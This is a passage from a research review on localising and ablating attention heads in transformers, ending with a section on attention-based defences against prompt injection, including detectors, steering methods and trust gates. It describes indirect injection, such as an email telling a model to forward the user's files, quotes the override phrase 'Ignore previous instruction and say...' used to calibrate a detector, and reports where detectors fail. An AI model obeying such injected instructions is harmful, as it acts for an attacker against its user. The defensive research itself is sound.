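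The experiments are also narrow, covering only the names task and a single true-or-false judgment at one token. Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that some component elsewhere might be unresponsive to the core in an intact model and activate only after an ablation. Their results don't rule out such a true backup. The law also doesn't replace Rushing and Nanda's rescaling effect on ordinary text, although rescaling explained at most 4.5% of the compensation that Ahmad and colleagues checked for it. The claim that self-repair has one explanation therefore goes beyond the evidence, but opposition already present before the ablation explains much of the self-repair in these two tasks.

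### Redundancy across layers

A selection can span several layers as well as several heads. Khan, P and Shaik (2026) studied this in *Deneb-Vritra* using Laya, a 421-million-parameter model that reads a text and chooses among several options. Each option has a name, a description and a marker token that the model uses to compute the option's score. When the researchers paired the names with the wrong descriptions, a fine-tuned version of Laya chose by name on 66.9% of 320 questions.

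The researchers then blocked only the attention from each marker to its option's name, so the heads can still carry other information. The table compares this with removing whole heads, and its last column gives accuracy when names and descriptions agree.

| Intervention | Questions | Follows the misplaced name | Accuracy with the original names |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | All 320 | 66.9% | 90.3% |
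| Block marker-to-name attention, layers 14–17 | All 320 | 16.2% | 90.0% |
| None | 160 held out | 75.0% | 90.3% |
| Block marker-to-name attention, layers 14–17 | 160 held out | 19.4% | 90.0% |
| Remove the 10 top-ranked heads | 160 held out | 66.9% | 87.5% |
| Remove the 80 top-ranked heads | 160 held out | 29.4% | 41.9% |

The held-out questions come from two subject areas that were not used to choose the layers and heads. All accuracies are measured on the full set of 320 questions.

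Blocking one layer at a time had less effect than blocking all four, and Khan and colleagues conclude that several layers read the name redundantly. But blocking layer 16 alone lowered the rate by 41.2 points, about four-fifths of the 50.7-point fall from blocking all four, so most of the reading happens in that layer. The reading is distributed much more evenly across heads, since no single head changed the rate by more than 8.8 points.

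The model also reads the descriptions in these layers, and they compete with the names. Versions trained with randomised names seldom followed a misplaced name, but they did so 56 to 58% of the time when Khan and colleagues blocked attention to the descriptions. Training had left the connection to the names in place and made the descriptions outweigh it. A test on the intact model would have suggested that the connection no longer mattered.

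These experiments locate a selection but don't identify the parts that direct it. Finding those parts would require tracing which earlier components make the markers attend to the names.

### Null results in single-cell models

Biologists train transformers on measurements of gene activity in individual cells and sometimes interpret attention between two genes as a sign that one regulates the other. In *Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability Reveals Attention Captures Co-Expression*, Kendiukhov (2026) tested whether Geneformer, which has 18 layers of 18 heads, relies on such attention to make predictions. Kendiukhov ranked the heads by how well their attention matched a database of known regulatory links, then removed the highest-ranked ones and measured how well the model predicted which genes would change when an experimenter suppressed another gene.

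Removing the top 5, 10, 20 or 50 heads did not significantly change the score, which started at 0.704 and fell no lower than 0.701 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). Removing 20 random heads lowered it to 0.697, a small but statistically significant drop. Kendiukhov attributes the null results to redundancy distributed across the network.

A simpler explanation may be that the ablation tests used predictions made from attention in layer 13, since the reported score for those predictions is the same as the starting score, 0.704. If so, removing anything after layer 13 could not have changed the score, which would explain why removing every head in layer 14 left it exactly the same. The signal that matches known regulation is concentrated in late layers, so many of the top-ranked heads may come too late to affect the score, whereas a random set would include more early heads. Removing the top-ranked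 heads did change the model's outputs, 23 times as much as removing the same number of random heads.

The prediction task may also require little of this information. The variation in a gene's activity between cells, a statistic that requires no model, scored 0.881 by itself, and predictions did not improve when attention was added to simple statistics like this one. If parts are redundant, removing enough of them together should cause serious damage, as it did in the sorting models. None of these ablations caused such damage, so the heads could equally be irrelevant to the task.

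### Whether the module is a larger set

Redundancy might mean that control isn't modular, because no part researchers can locate is necessary. Or the module might be larger than the set of parts they removed. The results on induction support the second explanation in some models, since removing a whole community of heads destroyed far more of the ability than removing its clearest members. The results on sorting models also support it.

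Any network fails if an experimenter removes enough of it, so enlarging the set until something breaks proves little. Removing the set should do more damage than removing other sets of the same size, and it should leave the model's other abilities intact. Laya's marker-to-name connections come closest to meeting these conditions. Blocking them reduced the reliance on names in held-out questions and hardly changed accuracy with the original names, while blocking other connections in the same layers reduced that reliance little or not at all. Removing the 80 heads also had a larger effect than removing random sets of 80, but it cut the model's accuracy by more than half. The module in Laya is therefore easier to isolate as a set of connections than as a set of heads.

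A larger set is also harder to define if its members change with the input. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Effective Does Not Mean Useful*, removed single heads from a vision transformer and rescaled another head in the same layer to see how much of the damage it could undo. Of five candidates, the most frequent best substitute was best on only 31% of 32 images, compared with nearly 30% expected if the best substitute were random for each image. The best substitute usually stayed the same after a slight change of colour, but seldom for a different image. Even the best candidate, rescaled separately for each image, undid only 37% of the damage on average.

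If heads that control attention behave this way, a fixed module would have to include every head that acts as a substitute on some input, and these could make up much of a layer. This would fit the gating experiments in which a head's role changed with the random seed. Training that discourages overlap between layers, as per-layer supervision aims to do, might reduce the number of substitutes.

A small loss after an ablation doesn't always mean that a larger set of components needs to be removed, though. If counterweights, the components that work against the behaviour, are hiding the loss, the experimenter has already found the right part and has only underestimated its contribution. Removing the counterweights too would make the damage look even smaller, because they were opposing the behaviour. Varying the strength of the ablation and measuring the surviving components first would show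 whether the set is too small or counterweights are hiding the loss.

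## How far the localisation methods can be trusted

Counterweights and backup heads can mislead an experimenter even when an ablation works as intended. Errors in the measurement itself can also make heads that do little look convincingly important.

### Attention weights as explanations

Reading a network's attention weights is the easiest way to find out what it selects. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, argued that these weights don't explain a network's predictions. The weights were often uncorrelated with gradient-based measures of how much each word mattered. They also shuffled the attention weights of trained networks and, for each text separately, searched for the weights that differed most from the originals but left the prediction almost unchanged. They easily found very different weights that gave equivalent predictions.

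Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the correlation results but objected to the search. A trained network computes its attention weights using parameters learned with the rest of the network, whereas Jain and Wallace overwrote the weights by hand. The film reviews in one dataset average 179 tokens and the network gives each a single yes-or-no verdict, so many weightings will produce the same verdict. On two news datasets, giving every word equal weight lowered the F1 score (a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1) by less than 0.01, so the networks hardly needed attention there and altering it could not reveal much.

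Wiegreffe and Pinter then trained new networks to match the original's predictions while attending as differently as possible. Each network had to use one set of parameters for all texts, which was harder than altering the attention for each text separately, but it worked. On film reviews, the average difference in attention was 0.405 out of a maximum of 0.693, and the new network's F1 score was 0.906, compared with 0.902 for the original.

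They also tested whether attention weights are useful outside the network that learned them. A simpler network processed each word separately from its neighbours, and fixed weights determined how much each word counted. The table gives its F1 scores.

| Source of the weights | Diabetes records | Anaemia records | Single review sentences | Film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal for every word | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
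| Learned by the simpler network | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Original network | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Network trained to attend differently | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

Both sides were partly right. The original weights clearly contain information about which words matter, but other weights can give the same prediction and, as the anaemia result shows, can sometimes do as well. The dispute mainly concerned recurrent networks with one attention layer just before the output. A transformer has many layers of heads, and by the later layers the vector at a word's position also contains information from other words.

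Averaging a transformer's attention over all its heads is unreliable, according to Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*. Their method, AT2, instead learns how far to trust each head:

influence of a passage = Σ θ_h × (attention that head h gives the passage)

The coefficients θ_h were fitted by removing random sets of tokens from 2,000 training examples, 32 times each, and measuring how the probability of the model's response changed. They predicted the effect of removing tokens from new texts about as well as methods that need at least 32 extra runs for every text. Attention weights can therefore be a good guide to which tokens influence a response, once ablations have shown which heads to rely on. But a large coefficient shows only that a head's attention correlates with this influence, and the head itself may not carry it.

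Changing the attention of all heads at once is a poor test of whether attention matters. In *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, Dangal and Shakya (2026) added a constant to the attention scores of articles, prepositions and punctuation in every head. The largest constant, 2, raised attention to these tokens by 16 to 24%. Predictions did not improve in GPT-2 or a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, seemed to get worse in a 3-billion-parameter one, and changed in both directions in OPT-1.3B. Dangal and Shakya conclude that these tokens matter because of what their vectors contain, and that the attention they receive is largely a by-product. However, they confirmed the rise in attention only at a distance of five tokens, while the null results are for distances of 40 to 90, and the Llama results come from only two random seeds. Even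 a solid null result would not rule out that a few heads' attention is crucial, since the change affected useful and irrelevant heads alike.

A more precise test separates a component's effect on later attention from its other effects. *Language Models Grow Less Humanlike beyond Phase Transition* describes how to do this:

1. Run the intact model and record every head's attention weights.
2. Run it again with the chosen head ablated, but hold all attention weights at their recorded values.

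If the attention weights are held fixed during an ablation, the ablation can change what later heads copy but not where they attend. Most of the damage from ablating a component that controls attention should therefore disappear under this procedure. *Language Models Grow Less Humanlike beyond Phase Transition* (2025) reports similar results from this procedure and from ordinary zeroing, which suggests that steering other heads was not the main reason the ablated heads mattered.

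### The choice of replacement value

*Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) distinguishes two kinds of harm that ablating a component can do: deletion and spoofing. Deletion is the loss of information the component carried about the input, and it is the only one of the two that a test of necessity should measure. Spoofing occurs when the replacement value disrupts later components, either by signalling a different input or by creating a combination of signals that never occurred in training.

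To reduce spoofing, Li and Janson replace the component's output with the constant that does the least harm:

a* = the value of a that minimises the average of loss(output with the component fixed at a, original output)

The constant used in optimal ablation is the same for every input, so it carries no information about which input the model is processing. On average, no other replacement chosen without regard to the input does less harm. Li and Janson attribute any extra damage from zero, mean or resample ablation to spoofing.

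They compared the methods on every head and MLP in GPT-2 small, using the names task. They used counterfactual ablation as the reference, which takes the replacement from a matching sentence with three unrelated names. The last column gives the damage from the optimal constant as a share of each method's damage.

| Replacement | Rank correlation with counterfactual ablation | Share for the median component |
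|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.590 | 11.1% |
| Mean | 0.825 | 33.0% |
| Value from another sentence in the task | 0.828 | 17.7% |
| Mean over counterfactual sentences | 0.833 | 31.7% |
| Optimal constant | 0.907 | 100% |
| Counterfactual | 1 | 88.9% |

Zeroing the median component did about nine times as much damage as replacing it with the optimal constant. The ranking of components under zeroing was also quite different from the ranking under counterfactual ablation, so a search that uses zeros may select different heads.

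Li and Janson fit the optimal constant to the task, so, like the mean in mean ablation, it can supply anything that is true of every sentence in the task, such as the fact that a name occurs twice. A component that detects this repetition could then look unimportant.

Replacing activations with values from unrelated text can do more damage than setting them to zero. *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads* (Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama) replaced a random half of the entries in the heads' outputs, before the output matrix, in four models. Mistral 7B's next-token accuracy fell from 60.1% to 51.3% when each entry was set to its most common value, to 49.7% with the mean and to 48.0% with zero. With values taken from random characters, random tokens or generated text, it fell to between 17.9% and 27.0%. In a vision transformer, the mean, zero and the most common value gave nearly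 the same accuracy. Because the entries were chosen at random, the study compares how much damage each method does, not how the methods rank components.

For some heads, it matters little whether ablation replaces their output with zeros or with a mean. When Bair and colleagues used means instead of zeros for their five mathematics heads in Llama-3.1-8B, the loss on word problems was 36.3 points instead of 40.6. Ablating five random heads lowered the score by about 6 points, with a standard deviation almost as large. Mean ablation can also be too mild to be informative. In preliminary tests for *Thinking Sparks!* (2025), a study of heads in reasoning models, it often barely distinguished one group of heads from another. That study therefore used zeros, and it treats a large effect as evidence only that the model's performance depends on the heads when they are removed completely. Even this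 claim requires care, because zeroing a component can change its signal by a different amount on every prompt.

### Faithfulness scores

Researchers often summarise a circuit by its faithfulness, the share of the model's behaviour that remains when they ablate everything outside the circuit. Wang and colleagues reported 87% for the names circuit. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, recalculated this figure with other reasonable methods and got results from below 0% to above 100%.

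Three experimental choices caused the scores to vary. An experimenter can ablate whole components or only the connections between them, replace the ablated activations with means or with values from another sentence, and treat all token positions alike or keep only those the circuit specifies. Ablating connections at specified positions matches the published circuit best, but the median score with this method was well over 100%. A score that high implies that the parts left out of the circuit work, on balance, against the right answer.

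The result even depends on whether the averaging comes before or after the percentage is calculated. Suppose the full model separates the two names by 4 logits on one prompt and 1 on another, and the circuit separates them by 2 on both. Averaging the gaps first gives 2/2.5 = 80%. Calculating a percentage for each prompt first gives 50% and 200%, which average 125%. Miller and colleagues also found that the second method gave a higher percentage for the real circuit.

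Definitions of faithfulness also differ. In Pythia-70M, a circuit for one type of ambiguous sentence separated the possible continuations 3.48 times as strongly as the full model did, according to *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024). As a simple ratio, its faithfulness is 348%. *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis* (2025) instead defines faithfulness as

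1 − |model's performance − circuit's performance| / model's performance

This would give the same circuit a score of 1 − 2.48, or −148%. The second definition is better for judging whether a circuit reproduces the model, because it lowers the score of a circuit that outperforms the model.

Miller and colleagues argue that some of the disagreement comes from differences in the task being tested. They studied tiny transformers compiled from known programs. In one, a head needs each token's position to calculate what proportion of the characters so far are "x". Zeroing the connection that supplies the positions removes this information, but replacing its signal with the signal from another input preserves it, because the positions are the same in every input. The connection therefore belongs to the circuit under zero ablation but not under resample ablation. Three automated search methods had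 seemed to miss part of the correct circuit, but all three recovered it perfectly when they used the same type of ablation that was used to define it.

This defence doesn't cover differences between prompts. Even with a single method, the names circuit's scores varied widely between prompts, and a few reached tens of thousands of percent. A circuit can match the model on average because its errors on individual prompts cancel out. Wang and colleagues also measured where the name movers attended, so their claim that the inhibition heads steer the name movers is less vulnerable to these problems.

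High faithfulness doesn't show that a circuit is necessary. *Beyond Transfer Accuracy* (2026) tested a comparison set of heads labelled "near-zero" in a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. Keeping only these heads and zeroing all the others preserved 69.9% of the accuracy, yet removing them lowered it by only 5.6%. The paper suggests that the model has redundant heads, or that some heads outside the set interfere with the task.

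*Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* uses separate formal tests to check whether a circuit preserves the model's behaviour, whether the behaviour is confined to the circuit, and whether the circuit is minimal, with no unnecessary parts. Of the six circuits it tested, those built into a model by hand came close to the ideal, while those discovered in trained models met the criteria to varying degrees.

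### Patching one direction

Patching a single direction in a component's output looks more precise than patching the whole output, but it can create a signal that the model never uses. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) call this an interpretability illusion in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?*

Suppose a vector has two entries. The first is −1 for one prompt and 1 for another, but later layers ignore it. The second would change the answer, but it is 0 for both prompts. Copying the whole vector from the second prompt into the first changes (−1, 0) to (1, 0), which has no effect. Now suppose the experimenter copies only the part that lies along the diagonal direction (1, 1)/√2:

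(−1, 0) + √2 × (1, 1)/√2 = (0, 1)

The second entry is now 1, and the answer changes. The diagonal direction seems to control the answer because the patch has activated a dormant route. A search that optimises a direction for its effect on the answer can produce such a combination. Makelov and colleagues found cases of this in the names task and in factual recall, but they also showed that a subspace can be a real part of the mechanism.

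In a 2024 reply, Wu and colleagues argued that the definition is too broad, because intuitive and desirable explanations can also count as illusions under it. They attributed the practical examples to how Makelov and colleagues had trained and evaluated their directions. Patching the whole vector as well is a useful check under either position. If only the chosen direction has an effect, as in the example, the effect may be artificial. In the lookback experiments on Llama, the two patches gave the same results.

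### Several circuits for one behaviour

Even an accurate test may not identify a unique circuit. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux and colleagues (2025) trained small networks on logical functions and enumerated the possible explanations. Several circuits could reproduce the same behaviour, and a single circuit could have several interpretations. Large language models are too big to search exhaustively, but Li and Subramani found little overlap between the circuits produced by two search methods, which suggests that circuits in these models may not be unique either.

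A circuit can also depend on the examples used to find it. *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis* proposes a robustness score that measures how much a circuit's connections overlap with those found by repeating the search on an altered dataset. The score is 1 if the circuit does not change. A high score shows that the search is reproducible, but not that the circuit is correct, because a search can produce the same error each time.

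Repeating the training is a stronger test if the runs are independent. *Dissecting Jet-Tagger Through Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) studies a 16-head transformer that classifies particle jets. Zeroing either of the two most important heads lowered the model's logit difference by about 1.5, and the ranking of the heads was consistent across five training seeds. This consistency is surprising because heads in the same layer are interchangeable before training, so independent runs should often give the same role to heads with different numbers. The runs may have shared some starting conditions, which would make their agreement weaker evidence that the circuit doesn't depend on initialisation.

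### Whether location predicts where to intervene

Finding where a model stores information doesn't necessarily show where to change it. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023), Hase and colleagues used causal tracing, a form of activation patching, to locate facts in a model's MLP layers. They then edited the weights of different layers to replace one fact with another. The tracing results didn't help predict which layer would be best to edit. In one variant of the problem, the tracing results were related to editing success, but the choice of layer predicted success much better.

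One reason, Makelov and colleagues suggest, is that an edit can work by activating a dormant route that the model did not use to recall the fact. A successful edit is therefore weak evidence that the model recalls the fact at the edited location, and knowing where the model does recall it gives little guidance on where to edit.

The closest test for attention is Lindsay and Miller's, which found that a feature map's preferences in vision networks poorly predicted the effect of amplifying it. An equivalent test for attention heads in a language model would rank the heads by patching, scale each head's output or steer its queries, and measure how well the ranking predicts the results.

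MIB, a 2025 benchmark by Mueller and colleagues, compares localisation methods on four tasks and five models. One part scores the circuits each method finds on how much performance they preserve and how closely they match the full model. The best methods on this part used gradients to estimate the effect of patching, or trained a mask over the model's components. The other part tests whether a method can find where a model represents a particular variable, such as the position of a name. Methods trained on examples of that variable did best, while sparse-autoencoder features did no better than ordinary neurons. A good score shows that a method works on these tasks, but it doesn't show that a controlling component exists in a new task.

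### Selection and matched controls

The highest scores in a large set are partly due to luck. Suppose a model has 1,000 heads, none of which affects a task, and measurement noise gives each head's estimated effect a standard deviation of 1 percentage point. If the errors are independent and normally distributed, the five largest estimates will average nearly 3 points. On new data, the estimates for those same five heads will average about zero. Comparing them with random heads on the original data doesn't correct for this, because the random heads were not selected for high scores.

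Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, shows how to avoid this. The task for GPT-2 small was to continue a repeated sequence of four words. Huang ranked all 144 heads on 100 examples, then measured the effect of the top five on another 100. The table gives the average fall in the log-probability of the correct word from zeroing a single head.

| Heads | Average fall (nats) | Middle 90% of control sets |
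|---|---|---|
| Top five from the first half | 0.412 | – |
| 1,000 random sets of five | 0.029 | −0.033 to 0.113 |
| 1,000 sets from the same layers | 0.051 | 0.001 to 0.098 |

No control set matched the top five heads. The same-layer sets also excluded the chosen heads, unlike the layer-matched control in Pythia-2.8B. The ranking was almost identical in the two halves (correlation 0.974), so chance had little effect in this case.

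The heads were not clearly specific to copying. Their effect on copying exceeded their effect on arithmetic by 0.139 nats, but 7.8% of random sets of heads showed at least as large a difference. In a larger run, the difference shrank to 0.056 nats and the share rose to 27.4%. The heads in DistilGPT2, a smaller relative of GPT-2, however, passed this test. Three of GPT-2's five heads were in the first layer, where no earlier head could have supplied the information an induction head needs. The heads whose removal most damages performance on a copying task are therefore not necessarily the ones that find the word to copy.

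Huang also found an easy mistake in existing code that can change the whole result. GPT-2 places its heads' outputs side by side and then multiplies them by the output matrix, which mixes them. Zeroing one head's 64 entries before the multiplication removes that head. The mistake is to zero 64 entries afterwards, which removes a small part of every head's contribution. The effects measured in these two ways had a correlation of only 0.057, and the two top-five lists had no heads in common.

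Measuring only accuracy would have hidden much of this. GPT-2 got 99.5% of the copying examples right, so ablating a head could lower the model's confidence considerably without changing an answer. It got none of the arithmetic right, so no ablation could lower its accuracy further. Log-probabilities could still change in both tasks, but even with that measure, a task the model can't do is a weak test of specificity, because there is no working ability for the ablation to leave intact.

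### What a localisation claim should report

A claim to have located a part that controls attention should report at least:

- the exact intervention, including where in the computation it acts, which token positions it covers and what value it puts in;
- the result with a second replacement value, or the reason why only one suits the question;
- the effect on the selecting head's attention weights as well as on the answer, and how much of the damage remains when later attention is held fixed;
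- a continuous measure such as log-probability, with its spread across prompts;
- the effect on examples that played no part in choosing the component, compared with many random sets of the same size and from the same layers that exclude it;
- the effect on other tasks that the intact model can do;
- how much the located set changes when the search is repeated with new examples, another search method and, where affordable, an independently trained model.

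## Safety uses of attention interventions and how reliable they are

Developers can use attention for safety by monitoring it to detect attacks, redirecting it so that the model follows the right text, or disabling a part that causes problems. Monitoring requires the least evidence because a head's attention only has to change reliably when something goes wrong, even if the head doesn't cause the problem. Redirecting a head's attention works only if the head affects the model's behaviour. Disabling a head also requires that no other part of the model compensates for its loss.

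Much of the research concerns prompt injection, in which an attacker hides an instruction in text that the model should treat as data. For example, an email the model is asked to summarise might contain an order to forward the user's files. Attacks that arrive through outside content, such as emails, web pages or the output of software tools, are called indirect prompt injections. They are possible because a language model processes trusted and untrusted text as one sequence of tokens.

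### Watching attention for prompt injection

Hung, Ko and colleagues (2024), in *Attention Tracker*, found that certain heads attend strongly from the last token of a prompt to the instruction the model should follow. When the data contains an injected instruction, these heads shift their attention towards it. Attack types that succeeded more often drew more attention away from the original instruction.

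Their detector, Attention Tracker, uses this shift in four steps:

1. Give the model the instruction "Say" and a random word, followed by one of 30 random sentences. Record how much attention each head gives the instruction from the last token.
2. Repeat this with a simple attack, "Ignore previous instruction and say...", added to each sentence.
3. Keep the heads for which (mean without attack − 4 standard deviations) > (mean with attack + 4 standard deviations).
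4. For each new input, average the kept heads' attention to the instruction, and raise an alarm if the average is below a threshold.

Attention Tracker needs no extra run because the model already computes these attention weights. Hung and colleagues measured its performance by AUROC, the probability that a detector rates a randomly chosen attack as more suspicious than a randomly chosen harmless input. Random guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. Across five models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters, Attention Tracker scored between 0.97 and 1.00 on two sets of mostly simple, single-turn prompts.

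In Llama-3-8B, the third step kept three of the 1,024 heads, or about 0.3%. These scored 0.986 on one dataset, compared with 0.821 from averaging all the heads and 0.869 from a stricter rule that kept about one head. A few heads therefore carry a clear signal on this kind of prompt, but the experiment doesn't show that they make the model obey the attacker.

### Whether the same heads work elsewhere

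Hung and colleagues argued that the chosen heads generalise across datasets. Kawasaki and Lee (2026), in *Attention-based Classification for Indirect Prompt Injection*, tested this on agents, models that carry out tasks by calling software tools. They also built an alternative, AttnDA, which uses every head and gives each one the weight

(mean with attack − mean without attack) / (variance with attack + variance without attack)

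apart from a small correction that keeps the weights stable. The means and variances refer to the share of a head's attention that goes to the instruction rather than the data. The table gives the average AUROC over five models, first with detectors fitted to Hung's synthetic sentences and then with detectors fitted to other examples from the same benchmark.

| Benchmark | Attention Tracker, synthetic | AttnDA, synthetic | Attention Tracker, same benchmark | AttnDA, same benchmark |
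|---|---|---|---|---|
| deepset (short prompts) | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.92 |
| LLMail-Inject (emails) | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.89 |
| InjecAgent (tool outputs) | 0.72 | 0.83 | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| AgentDojo (multi-step tasks) | 0.57 | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.94 |

On AgentDojo, Attention Tracker was barely better than chance even after Kawasaki and Lee chose its heads using AgentDojo data. In Qwen2-1.5B, the one model they examined in detail, 41.7% of heads attended more to the user's instruction during an attack, and Attention Tracker discards all such heads. AttnDA's weights for AgentDojo were also nearly unrelated to its weights for the other datasets (cosine similarities of 0.06 to 0.17, where 1 means identical directions). Resampling the AgentDojo data gave weights with a similarity of 0.80, so noise alone doesn't explain the difference.

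AttnDA's 0.94 comes from only 51 AgentDojo examples for both training and testing. When Kawasaki and Lee trained AttnDA on any of the other three benchmarks, it scored only 0.62 to 0.65 on AgentDojo. An operator would therefore need examples of attacks from the setting where the agent will work. HiddenLayer, an AI security company, sponsored the study.

Storing the attention weights also raised peak memory use from 1.7 to 9.6 gigabytes at 2,048 tokens. Both detectors need only the weights at the last token, so a better implementation could use less memory.

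Other tests of Attention Tracker disagree even more. Qin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) report in *BASIS* that it ranked attacks perfectly in six models with up to 32 billion parameters. But Jia, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *AlignSentinel* that it missed 49 to 95% of direct injections, depending on the subject area. Much of the difference probably comes from how each paper defines an attack. Qin and colleagues inserted a separate task into the data, whereas Jia's direct injections are user requests that contradict a constraint in the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions). The threshold in Jia's test may also have flagged too few inputs, since it raised false alarms on at most 2% of harmless ones.

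Jia and colleagues point out that some instructions in outside text are legitimate, such as a grammar tool telling a writing assistant to simplify complex sentences. Their detector uses attention from all the heads to sort inputs by whether they contain conflicting instructions, compatible instructions or none. On their own benchmark, it separated conflicting instructions from the rest with almost no errors. However, GPT-4o wrote both the training and test examples, so the two sets may share patterns that real attacks lack. On the rule-following part of an outside benchmark, the simpler version of the detector missed 10 to 16% of conflicting instructions, while the better version missed 4% with Qwen3-8B.

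### Attacks that are present and attacks that succeed

A model may process an injected instruction without following it. Gupta and Tembey (2026), in *Are You Reading the Right Thing?*, compared detectors on successful and failed attacks, using 2,000 attacks and 1,000 harmless inputs for each of two models, Qwen3.6-35B and Gemma-4-26B. One detector, Attention Tracker, separated successful attacks from harmless inputs well, with an AUROC of 0.949 in Qwen and 0.887 in Gemma. For failed attacks, its AUROC was only 0.691 in Qwen and 0.636 in Gemma.

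By contrast, PIShield, a detector that reads the residual stream at the last token, scored lower for successful attacks (0.637 and 0.821) than for failed ones (0.898 and 0.980). Gupta and Tembey suggest that an obvious injection is easy for the model to recognise and reject, while attention to the injected text reflects how much that text influences the answer.

This fits the idea that attention helps determine which instruction the model follows, but the evidence is correlational, and successful attacks may also differ from failed ones in wording or length. Gupta and Tembey, who work for a security vendor, used a single prompt format and adapted some of the detectors to it. One could test the causal claim by returning the heads' attention to the original instruction and checking whether the model stops obeying the attack.

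Qin and colleagues trained one classifier to detect injections and another to predict whether they would succeed. For Qwen3-8B, the detection classifier used only about 10 heads per task, while the success classifier typically used 100 to 300. The two classifiers' weights were nearly unrelated. More than 10 heads may carry the detection signal, because the training method favours small sets and a few good heads are enough for an easy task. But predicting success evidently required evidence from many heads, so these results give little support to the idea that a small module determines which instruction the model follows.

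The combined system, BASIS, rejects an input only if it predicts that the input contains an injection and that the injection will succeed. This avoids rejecting inputs that the model could have handled safely. In a sentiment classification test with the most basic instruction, Qwen3-8B resisted 322 of 500 attacks. Attention Tracker would have rejected all 322, while BASIS rejected 12.4% of them.

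BASIS also lets some successful attacks through. Qin and colleagues report these misses as a share of all attacks, which never exceeded 3.8% in this test. The share was higher among attacks that would have succeeded. With one of the six instruction templates, BASIS missed nine of the 43 such attacks, or 21%.

A detector can also wait until the model has begun to answer. *Attention is All You Need to Defend Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (2025) describes one that reads attention from the first few response tokens and learns which tokens and heads to rely on. It aims to catch instructions that attackers disguise as harmless data. Waiting gives the detector more evidence about what the model is doing, but it has to flag an attack before the agent acts.

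### Why most alarms can be false

Even an accurate detector raises mostly false alarms if attacks are rare. For example, if a detector catches 95% of attacks and wrongly flags 1% of harmless inputs, and one in every 1,000 inputs is an attack, about 91% of its alarms would be false.

| Out of 100,000 inputs | Number | Alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks | 100 | 95 |
| Harmless inputs | 99,900 | 999 |
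| Total | 100,000 | 1,094 |

Only 95 of the 1,094 alarms, about 9%, are real. For half of them to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.1%. The problem is worse for agents because they read many inputs in one task. If errors are independent, an agent that reads 50 harmless tool outputs has about a 40% chance of at least one false alarm.

AUROC averages over all thresholds, so it doesn't show whether a detector meets this standard. Small tests can't show it either, because a detector that raises no false alarms on n harmless inputs could still plausibly have a true false-alarm rate as high as about 3/n. Demonstrating a rate below 0.1% therefore takes about 3,000 harmless inputs. Gupta and Tembey used 1,000 for each model, which is large for this field.

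A high rate of false alarms matters much more if each alarm stops the agent or requires a person to decide than if it only triggers a second check that uses few resources.

### Raising attention to marked text

Redirection changes the attention weights instead of measuring them. *Tell Your Model Where to Attend* (2023) introduced PASTA, a method in which a user marks the part of a prompt to emphasise. In selected heads, PASTA multiplies the attention to everything else by a small number, then rescales the attention weights to sum to one. The model's parameters don't change. Across four tasks, PASTA improved LLaMA-7B's accuracy by an average of 22% over prompting with worked examples.

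*Enhancing Instruction Following of LLMs via Activation Steering with Dynamic Rejection* (2026) notes that PASTA needs hundreds to thousands of examples and an exhaustive search to choose which heads to steer. InstABoost, from *Instruction Following by Principled Boosting Attention of Large Language Models* (2025), avoids the search by multiplying attention to the instruction by the same factor in every head. On 15 tasks, it matched or outperformed instruction prompting, other ways of steering attention, and several methods that alter the residual stream.

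Too much attention to an instruction can damage the rest of the answer. Suppose one head gives the instruction 10% of its attention and another gives it 60%. Multiplying both by five and rescaling each head's attention to total 100% gives 36% and 88%. The increase was probably unnecessary for the second head, which now has only 12% of its attention left for the text it should process.

SpotLight, described in *Spotlight Your Instructions* (2025), therefore sets a target share of attention and intervenes only when the actual share falls below it. With a target of 30%, it would raise the share in the first head and leave the second alone. SpotLight improved instruction following on four tasks in seven models with 3 to 72 billion parameters, without reducing the quality of the text. However, it makes generation slower, according to the 2026 paper on dynamic rejection. That paper's method, DIRECTER,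 adjusts the strength of steering at each step according to whether the resulting text remains plausible.

The obvious alternative to steering is a better prompt. *It Is Not About What You Say* (2024) considers PASTA alongside marked prompting, which puts asterisks, quotation marks or tags around the important text. Marking adds only a few tokens and needs no access to the model's internals, so steering is worth the extra work only if it performs sufficiently better. PASTA's 22% gain was over prompting with worked examples in an early 7-billion-parameter model, and newer models that follow instructions better may leave less room for improvement.

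Emphasis also provides no security by itself, because someone has to decide which text to emphasise. If the emphasised text includes an attacker's text, emphasis strengthens the attack.

### Gates between trusted and untrusted text

Shilov, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Heads of Security*, let training determine how each head should treat untrusted text. The surrounding software labels every token as trusted, untrusted or part of the chat template, the fixed markers that separate speakers. Each head then has a learned gate between 0 and 1 for every pair of labels:

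weight(i, j) ∝ exp(score(i, j)) × gate(label of i, label of j)

If a head gives a trusted and an untrusted token equal scores, and their gates are 1 and 0.1, their attention weights become 0.91 and 0.09. These gates change where a head attends, much like the masks in Liu's attention-schema agents and unlike the output gates that replace attention sinks.

The method trains only the gates, which are 46,080 numbers for Llama-3.3-70B. Each training example contains a user's instruction and an injected one, and training rewards the response that follows the user's instruction. SecAlign, the main comparison, uses similar examples but fine-tunes the model more broadly.

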